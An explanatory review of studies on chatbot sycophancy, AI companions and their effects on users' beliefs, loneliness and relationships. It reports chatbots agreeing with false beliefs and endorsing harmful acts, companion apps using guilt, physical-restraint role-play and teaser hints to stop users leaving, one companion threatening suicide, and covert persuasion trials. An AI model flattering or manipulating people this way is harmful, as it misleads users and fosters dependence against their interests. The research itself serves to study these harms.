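A company could cause sycophancy without rewarding popularity. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound friendlier while aiming to keep the same content. An earlier version of their study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a training set of 1,617 conversations. The researchers trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original.

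The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models gave wrong answers 4 to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Training the models to be warmer raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions.

The gap widened in the situations where people might most want a friendly reply:

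| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11 points |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, the user is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model politely disagrees, while the warm model expresses sympathy and then agrees that the Earth is flat.

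Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on replies rewritten to sound cold and direct. Those models performed about as well as the originals or better. The warm models did nearly as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. This suggests they still had the knowledge in general but were less likely to state facts when a friendly person might hesitate to. The warm models' replies were also shorter, but this explained little of the difference in performance.

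The likely reason is that models learn from human writing, in which warmth and tact often go together. People soften bad news for friends, and a model that learns to sound like a friend may pick up the habit. A company might break this link by training on replies that are both warm and willing to disagree. But a company that changes only the tone, expecting the content to stay the same, may end up with a more sycophantic chatbot.

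### How sycophantic current models are

Most tests of sycophancy follow the same pattern as this one. Researchers ask a question with a known answer, then ask it again with a hint such as "I think the answer is London", and count how often the hint leads the model to a wrong answer. Another version challenges a correct answer by asking whether the model is sure. These tests are easy to score, but they can't show whether a chatbot flatters someone's poetry or takes their side in a quarrel. The experiment with susceptible users also shows that a chatbot can score well on average while treating a few users badly.

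Shapira and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which sycophancy persisted even in the most advanced models, and evidence that larger models tend to be more sycophantic. Greater ability alone may therefore not eliminate it. But the training experiments above used models from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced the leading chatbots of that time. This makes the experiments better evidence of how training produces sycophancy than of how sycophantic chatbots are in late 2026.

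### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps can also discourage people from ending a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots or just close the app. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and in very long conversations the share could exceed half. A farewell signals that a user is about to leave while the app can still reply.

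The team then tested six popular apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user in all 1,200 conversations. After it exchanged four messages with a companion, the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers judged whether each reply pressed the user to stay.

| App | Replies that pressed the user to stay |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
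| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's main figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app whose company has a legal duty to serve the public benefit. Including Flourish lowers the share to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies said the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the character physically holding the user back.

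Flourish shows that a companion doesn't have to behave like this. But the audit doesn't show how much of the pressure the companies intended. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Users had created many of these characters and may have made some of them clingy on purpose. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps in the headline figure, even though it had openly tried to make conversations longer. Its chatbot may have changed since 2023, or the company may have kept people talking in other ways.

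### Whether the pressure works

De Freitas and colleagues tested the same tactics in a randomised trial with 1,161 American adults. Each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye, as instructed. The chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

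| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Intention to stop using the app, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70 |

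Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer. The hint worked best, keeping people for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 after an ordinary farewell. A follow-up with 1,160 people found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send more messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person whom the chatbot had tried to restrain offered to come back after eight that evening. Chai's measure of success would have counted many of these replies as signs of interest.

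The immediate effect was small in absolute terms, at less than a minute and a half. That would hardly displace much time with friends, though it could add up for someone who chats several times a day. The participants were also paid, had no history with the companion, and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might find its pleas harder to refuse, or might have learned to ignore them. The trial didn't follow people afterwards, so it can't show whether they would have used the app more the next day.

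### Other ways of keeping people

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five companion apps as they stood in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script through each app, from signing up to cancelling a subscription, while others recorded 276 examples of "dark patterns", features that served the company at the user's expense. Many concerned money, such as a large subscribe button next to a tiny cross to decline.

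Other features gave people reasons to return. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day, and Linky and Paradot also rewarded them for turning on notifications. All three had levels for the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels could unlock more intimacy. When a user closed a chat in HiWaifu, a pop-up suggested similar characters.

The researchers also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most replied with sadness or asked for a reason. Nomi's companion begged the user not to go and said it would miss them deeply. The team sent only one such message per app, so the replies show that companions can respond this way, but not how often they do. The study also didn't compare companion apps with other kinds of app. Many mobile games offer daily rewards too, but companion apps attach them to something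 that presents itself as a friend.

These audits covered only the first hours of use. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Some companions coaxed users to keep talking, said they needed to be cared for or pushed the relationship to become more serious. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited participants through online communities and public posts about AI relationships, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is. But it suggests that the pressure on users can become much more intense than anything in a 15-minute experiment.

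### Whether companies want sycophancy

The evidence suggests that companies want people to keep using their products, and that the measures they use to track this can reward flattery. It fits this claim better than the stronger one critics often make, that companies make chatbots sycophantic on purpose because flattered users stay longer.

Some companies aim for longer use, and Chai's researchers said so openly. Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, but the goodbye audit shows no simple link between how an app makes money and how hard it presses people to stay. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, which pays more when people stay longer, yet among the five apps they had the two highest rates of pressing people to stay and also the lowest. A company that charges a flat monthly fee mainly needs people to renew, and may even lose money on a longer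 chat because it pays for the computing power behind each reply.

OpenAI's behaviour doesn't suggest that it wanted the flattery in GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days, even though people in the trial had liked it, and its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would change its training and the model's standing instructions to discourage such behaviour. A company has an obvious interest in saying this after a public embarrassment, so the withdrawal is stronger evidence than the statement. Still, OpenAI had released the update because the numbers looked good, and its good intentions did not prevent the problem while nobody was measuring it.

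Flattery can also be bad for business. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which people trusted a system less if it rarely challenged their mistakes. In the goodbye experiments, the clingiest replies made people much more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it.

But these consequences restrain a company only when users notice the tactic. The hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say kept people longest, without making them significantly more likely to say they would leave the app. A company that tried many replies and kept the most profitable would probably drop the grabbing and begging and keep the hint. Some users' grief when OpenAI retired GPT-4o also showed that they want an affectionate, approving chatbot, so a company that trains out these traits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

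Shapira and colleagues propose that companies reduce sycophancy by subtracting points from any reply that agrees with a user's false belief. In the earlier numerical example, a penalty of 0.2 points would cancel flattery's lead and keep flattery at 20% of replies, however strong the pressure. They proved that the penalty changes the chatbot's other behaviour as little as possible. They haven't yet tested it in full training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

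The penalty depends on recognising when a reply agrees with something false. This is fairly easy when a user gets the capital of France wrong, but much harder when he asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister, because there is no reference answer to check the reply against and the chatbot has only his side of the story.

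## Short experiments on what agreeable AI does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how readily chatbots take a user's side. A family quarrel has no reference answer, so they used other people's opinions as a rough one. They then ran three experiments on how users are affected when a chatbot sides with them.

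### Chatbots compared with human judges

The researchers gave 11 models three kinds of message: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole (a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly), and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They counted how many replies approved of what the user had done or planned, leaving out replies that took no clear position.

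| Message | Models that approved, on average | Humans who approved |
|---|---|---|
| Request for advice | 87% | 39% |
| Reddit post whose author readers had judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| Statement about a harmful act | 47% | No comparison |

The paper's main finding is that AI approved 49% more often than humans, which Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported as "49 percent more likely". That wording understates the result, because the figure is a gap in percentage points. On requests for advice, the models' approval rates were 38 to 55 points above the human rate of 39%, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. On average, the models approved more than twice as often as people.

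The Reddit result is harder to interpret. The humans scored 0% because the researchers chose only posts that readers had condemned. A model answering at random would have approved of about half, so the average of 51% could come from poor judgement as well as from flattery. The models also differed widely, from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. The requests for advice are better evidence that chatbots tend to side with the user.

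One Reddit user asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins was deliberate, because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up and blamed the park. The approval was often worded more neutrally. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

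### Imagined and real conflicts

In the first two experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined themselves in one of four conflicts based on Reddit posts. Readers had sided against the poster in each case, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done in the scenario, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an approving or a disapproving chatbot over eight rounds.

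All participants then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing something about themselves. The table compares participants who got approval with those who got disapproval.

| Experiment | Sense of being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 62% higher | 28% lower |
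| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or from AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects, about one point on a seven-point scale for how right people thought they were and half a point for their willingness to make amends. People may be harder to sway about a quarrel they remember than about one they have just read. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after the AI disapproved of what they had done, compared with 50% after it approved.

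A warm tone did no more damage than a machine-like one. The damage also didn't depend on whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply, although they trusted the reply more when they thought it came from a person. A flattering friend could therefore do the same harm in a single conversation, but a chatbot could do more harm overall by flattering people more often and being available at any hour.

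The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The experiments therefore compared approving replies with disapproving ones, and some of the difference may come from disapproving replies making people doubt themselves. Nobody knew who had been in the right in the live chat, so being less eager to apologise might be an improvement for some people, such as a woman whose brother had treated her badly.

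Another preregistered study, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), did use a neutral chatbot. After one conversation about a conflict, the 1,099 participants were no more likely to blame the other person if their chatbot had been sycophantic, and no worse at seeing that person's side. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because people can feel more justified without blaming the other person more. Cheng and colleagues had suggested that flattery makes people forget the other person's point of view, because the approving replies mentioned it less often. The new study is evidence against that explanation.

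### Political opinions and everyday decisions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested whether flattery has a similar effect on political opinions. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary model, another with a version told to validate their views, and a third with a version told to question them. A fourth group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

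The validating chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones did the opposite. People who had talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered it unbiased but the questioning one highly biased.

A third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effects of the chatbot's facts from those of its validation. One-sided facts were the main reason opinions became more extreme, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot could therefore make someone's views more extreme by mentioning only the evidence on their side, even without validating them.

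All this happened with chatbots that the researchers had told to flatter. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the standard models in the Rathje experiments had no effect on people's attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment gives more reason to doubt that ordinary chatbots push people to extremes. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided without help, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one told to be more sycophantic.

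The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving about eight arguments for a participant's first inclination for every five against. Yet people who talked to it moved away from that inclination, which brought the two sides closer together by 0.22 of a standard deviation compared with people who had no chat. This was probably because some of the opposing arguments were new to them. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Making it extra sycophantic removed most of this moderating effect, but didn't make people more extreme than those who had decided alone. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

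This is compatible with the experiments on conflicts. Someone deciding how to divide an investment has little pride at stake and can easily use a good counterargument. But if she asks whether she was right to leave her sister out of a party, she is asking about her own character, and the chatbot's approval already answers that question. People ask chatbots both kinds of question, though, and even a sycophantic reply may leave them better informed than no reply.

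### Whether people want to be flattered

Cheng and colleagues also found that participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

The willingness to return matters because a company that compared these two versions in a user trial would find that people were more satisfied with the approving one and probably returned to it more often. The company wouldn't see the harm, part of which falls on people who aren't customers and can't rate the model, such as the sister who never gets an apology. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem and call for regulators to require tests for sycophancy before a model's release.

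But the participants were choosing between approval and disapproval, so their preference for approval doesn't mean that people want as much flattery as possible. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. The researchers suggest that existing chatbots may already flatter people about as much as people like. They also tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy.

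People also differ in how agreeable they want a chatbot to be. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, well above the third expected by chance, but nearly half chose one of the others. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. There may therefore be a smaller market for a less agreeable chatbot.

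### How a careful reasoner can become falsely certain

Flattery might seem dangerous only to people who are vain or careless. A simple calculation shows why it isn't. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that her colleagues want her dismissed. She mentions this to a chatbot, and it agrees. The rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the belief is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

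If she assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong, each agreement doubles her odds of being right. Five agreements take her from even odds to 32 to 1, or about 97% certainty. Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumption is wrong if the chatbot agrees with everyone. It would then have agreed whether she was right or wrong, so her odds should have stayed even.

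*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT, turned this idea into a model of a whole conversation. The user wants to know, for example, whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure that they are. In each of 100 rounds she states an opinion, more likely the one she currently finds more probable. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of news, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. When it is impartial, it picks one at random. When it is sycophantic, it picks whichever best supports what she has just said, and makes something up if neither does.

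A user who trusts the chatbot multiplies her odds by 1.5 (60 ÷ 40) in favour of whichever answer each item supports. To become 99% certain of the wrong answer, she has to hear 12 more misleading items than accurate ones. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is under 1%. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, and the risk was already higher when the chatbot flattered the user in a tenth of rounds. When it flattered her in every round, she became falsely certain in half of the conversations. The chatbot supported whichever opinion she happened to voice first, which made her more likely to voice it again.

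In the model, a chatbot can also mislead people without lying. Suppose it can report only true news, and the user voices the wrong opinion. The chance that at least one of the two items supports her is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64%, so an agreeable chatbot can give her a supporting item that often. An impartial chatbot would do so only 40% of the time. Most of the true news she hears therefore supports her false belief. The same selective use of facts made opinions more extreme in the Rathje experiments.

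Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the chatbot might be flattering her, but she had to work out how often from its replies. She became falsely certain much less often than before. When the chatbot flattered her in 10 to 50% of rounds, however, the risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot. When it flattered her more often than that, she noticed and stopped believing it. Flattery was harder to detect when the chatbot used only true facts.

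Warnings seem to help real people even less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with an approving chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot but didn't clearly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The results can't rule out a small benefit. Everyone talked to an approving chatbot, so the experiment doesn't retest whether approval itself has an effect.

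The MIT model leaves out much of what protects people in practice. The simulated user considers a single yes-or-no question, never gets bored, and treats each item as new, independent evidence. She also never looks anything up or asks anyone else. Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, ordinary people must be too, but that holds only for people in the same position as the ideal reasoner. A stubborn person might ignore the chatbot, and someone with a sceptical sister can hear the other side from her. The model therefore shows how false certainty could arise, but not how common it is. It also gives some reason to think that sycophancy would become more dangerous if AI did replace human company, because people would then have fewer friends to contradict the chatbot.

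*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) takes a similar approach and adds an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule. Conlon and Schwardmann cite it as evidence that AI can strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation of their existing beliefs.

### Fifteen minutes with a companion

Julian De Freitas, who led the goodbye experiments, has also found evidence that AI companions help people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), participants spent 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another participant online, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to a chatbot that posed as a person. The researchers measured loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

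| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the companion and 7.1 with another person. These effects were similar, but not necessarily equal, because groups of about 50 people were too small to detect a modest difference. The researchers also excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, though the main results held when they included those people. The groups also differed in loneliness at the start. The loneliest group was the one led to believe the chatbot was a person, and the researchers had dropped everyone in it who realized otherwise.

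Larger experiments support the basic finding. In one, 1,381 people talked to a friendly companion called Jessie, a formal assistant, or a bot that only converted units, did arithmetic and corrected grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't fall with the limited bot. In another, the researchers asked 713 people about loneliness only after the conversation, because asking beforehand might prompt people to report an improvement. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, and those who had talked to the limited bot scored 36.9.

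Jessie seems to have helped mainly by making people feel heard, meaning understood and answered with attention and respect. People rated Jessie 71 out of 100 on this, the assistant 25 and the limited bot 12. Feeling heard accounted for more of the difference in loneliness than how competent the bot seemed. But participants rated their loneliness and how heard they felt at the same point, the end of the session, so feeling less lonely may have led them to rate the bot's listening more highly. The assistant was also deliberately cold, and showed "Processing your request, please wait" where Jessie appeared to be typing, so an ordinary chatbot might do better than the assistant did.

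A chatbot can make someone feel heard without telling them they are right. De Freitas and colleagues didn't vary how much the companion agreed with people, so their results don't show that flattery eases loneliness. In Cheng's experiments, approval made people less willing to apologise, and a warm tone didn't add to the effect. A companion that listened kindly and sometimes disagreed might therefore bring most of the relief with less of the harm. Training one may be difficult, though, because there is evidence that training for warmth also increases sycophancy.

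The relief also appears to be brief. In a week-long experiment, 314 people chatted with the companion every day, while 362 only reported how lonely they felt. The first group felt less lonely after each session, but the gap between the two groups didn't widen over the week. Erik Hermann, a marketing scholar who commented on the research for Schoenberger, called the finding "momentary relief from loneliness".

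### Strangers as stand-ins for friends

Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, objected in a letter to Science that popular online comments poorly reflect how people treat each other in real life. According to Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng pointed out that humans flatter too. Readers of r/AmITheAsshole have never met the person they are judging and lose nothing by being blunt. A friend who heard the same story might well say "you did nothing wrong".

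In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues answer that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict as the comparison because many users see AI as a neutral source of advice. They got similar results with paid online workers as the judges. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether friends would be closer to the chatbots or further from them.

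Comparing chatbots with strangers is a reasonable way to test whether chatbots are impartial, but it is much less useful for predicting what happens if people confide in AI instead of their friends. Friends may be nearly as approving as a chatbot at first, but they often know the other person involved, remember earlier quarrels, and have to live with the consequences of their advice. A friend who first says you did nothing wrong may suggest a few days later that you call the other person. A fairer test would give the same conflicts to people's actual friends and follow the advice over several conversations.

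The objection doesn't affect the experiments on willingness to apologise, because they compared two kinds of reply and didn't depend on how often humans approve. But it applies equally to the favourable evidence on loneliness. The "other person" in De Freitas's experiment was a stranger typing in a chat window for 15 minutes, which is a much lower standard to match than an evening with an old friend.

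### After the session ends

All these experiments measured what people felt, thought or intended soon after a conversation. Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether anyone later apologised, and someone who felt justified after the chat may still have done so. Participants also said they would return to the approving chatbot, but they may not have kept using it. The SocialAI users who enjoyed the attention at first tired of it within days.

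The loneliness results are consistent with either more or less human contact, since a man who feels better after 15 minutes with Jessie might ring a friend or no longer feel the need to. None of these experiments counted how often people saw each other afterwards. The researchers also decided who would talk to a chatbot and paid them for it, so the results don't show whether people would choose one on an evening when a friend was free. Cheng worries that "AI makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people", but to test that, researchers would have to follow people long enough to see whom they avoid.

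## Randomised trials lasting weeks

Several trials have followed people for two to eight weeks, long enough for some of the novelty to wear off and some habits to change. In most of them, researchers assigned participants a chatbot, or a particular version of one, and told them how often to use it. In one trial, researchers took AI away from people who already used it.

### What each kind of trial can show

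Trials that take AI away can reveal the effects of habits people already have. Suppose a man used to ring his mother for recipes and now asks ChatGPT. If researchers block ChatGPT, he may ring her the same evening. If they instead give him ten minutes a day with a companion app, they learn what those ten minutes do to him, but not what his existing habit does, because he still asks ChatGPT for recipes. Trials that give people AI are better for finding out which features matter, because researchers can compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, whereas a block removes every feature at once.

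Trials that give people AI are also getting harder to interpret, because few people are new to it and the comparison group may be using it at home. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Dora Zhao, who led the trial that took AI away, said that many experiments had already looked at people starting to use AI, and that her team wanted to study the effects of sustained use.

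But the effect of stopping for two weeks may not be equal and opposite to the effect of having started three years ago. Someone who let a friendship lapse over those three years may not revive it in two weeks, and the trial would then understate the harm. People may also treat giving up AI as a special occasion and make an extra effort to see their friends, in which case the trial would overstate the harm.

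### Assigned use and chosen use

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a professional-sounding voice or speak to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned each person to talk about anything, discuss a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for) or discuss a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

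Over the month, people became very slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers note that holidays or the time of year could have caused them.

Random assignment allows comparisons between the nine conditions, but the differences were tiny. For the same amount of daily use, people who spoke to either voice ended up less lonely than people who typed, with coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. They were also a little less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who conversed freely.

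Even these small differences are uncertain, because the researchers adjusted for how long each person chatted. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people who typed averaged 4.4. Comparing two people who both chatted for six minutes a day therefore means comparing a typical voice user with someone who typed for longer than usual and may have been having a worse month. Random assignment no longer ensures that the people being compared are alike, because they chose how long to chat after they were assigned.

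In the trial's best-known finding, people who chatted for longer ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people, and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. Average use ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28, but the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. The finding is consistent with displacement, but people may also have chatted more because they were already becoming lonelier. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign some people to use ChatGPT for half an hour a day and others for five minutes.

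People spent longer with ChatGPT's voices than with text, but they shared more of their problems and feelings when typing. This is evidence against the common assumption that a chatbot with a human voice will draw people in more deeply than text. The researchers' software also labelled 47% of ChatGPT's typed messages as empathetic, compared with 29% of those from its professional-sounding voice.

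### Making a chatbot friendlier

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users. They could have done this by giving it written instructions, but users can sometimes talk a chatbot out of those. Instead they changed the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it converts it into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one businesslike, to learn another list, a "steering vector", which they could add partway through the process:

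new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

When λ was 1, the chatbot joked, described its own feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the relationship. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as theirs at λ = 0.28.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ, from −1 to 1, and either personal topics or debates about British policy.

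In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging out of 100 than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points, because people found the friendlier versions a little less engaging than before and the colder ones more so. A company that tested only first impressions would have overestimated the lasting appeal of friendliness almost threefold. The novelty of SocialAI wore off similarly. People also liked a moderately friendly chatbot, with λ at 0.5, better than the friendliest one.

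Attachment, by contrast, seemed to grow. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over. Their sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with the friendlier versions, even as they felt less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way people with an addiction can want something more while liking it less. They found this combination of more wanting and less liking in 23% of participants. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the combination. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly reflect the sadness many people feel when something they have done every day for a month ends.

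None of this affected people's health or social lives much. The researchers combined loneliness and contact with family and friends into a single score for social health. People who used the friendly versions scored 0.04 of a standard deviation better than those who used the cold ones, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. That rules out a large effect of friendliness in either direction within a month, but talking to AI could still have had an effect, since both groups did so.

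People who had used the friendlier versions said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. If they act on that, the effects on their social lives might appear only later.

### Three weeks of flattery

The friendlier versions in that trial were also more sycophantic, so it can't separate the effect of friendliness from the effect of flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a trial that comes closer to separating them. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to one of four groups for three weeks. Participants in three groups had 12 conversations with a chatbot, which agreed with them in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged them in the third. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone. The fourth group had no assigned chatbot. The researchers chose topics on which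 agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

The flattered group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, though by a smaller margin than the neutral group.

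The researchers think that flattery raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot. In the flattered group the gap was 0.13 points, and the narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the trial didn't randomise how understood people felt, so this calculation can't establish that the comparison with AI caused the dissatisfaction. The researchers had also planned to treat satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so that result is tentative and needs further testing.

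A shorter experiment in the same paper suggests how contact might eventually fall. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 people imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were larger when the other person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

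The three-week trial found no fall in time spent with others, but measuring hours could miss a fall in how much people confide in each other. A woman who has discussed her divorce with a chatbot may still go to the pub with her friends on Friday but not mention it to them.

Flattery affected people with weaker social networks no more than other participants on any of the trial's main measures.

### Whether an AI friend could quietly change people's minds

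Someone who talks to the same chatbot every day might also come to share its opinions without noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

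Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 of a standard deviation, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. The covert approach probably had so little effect largely because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, which left few chances to argue. The researchers conclude that experiments which assign people to a persuasive conversation overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force people to have one.

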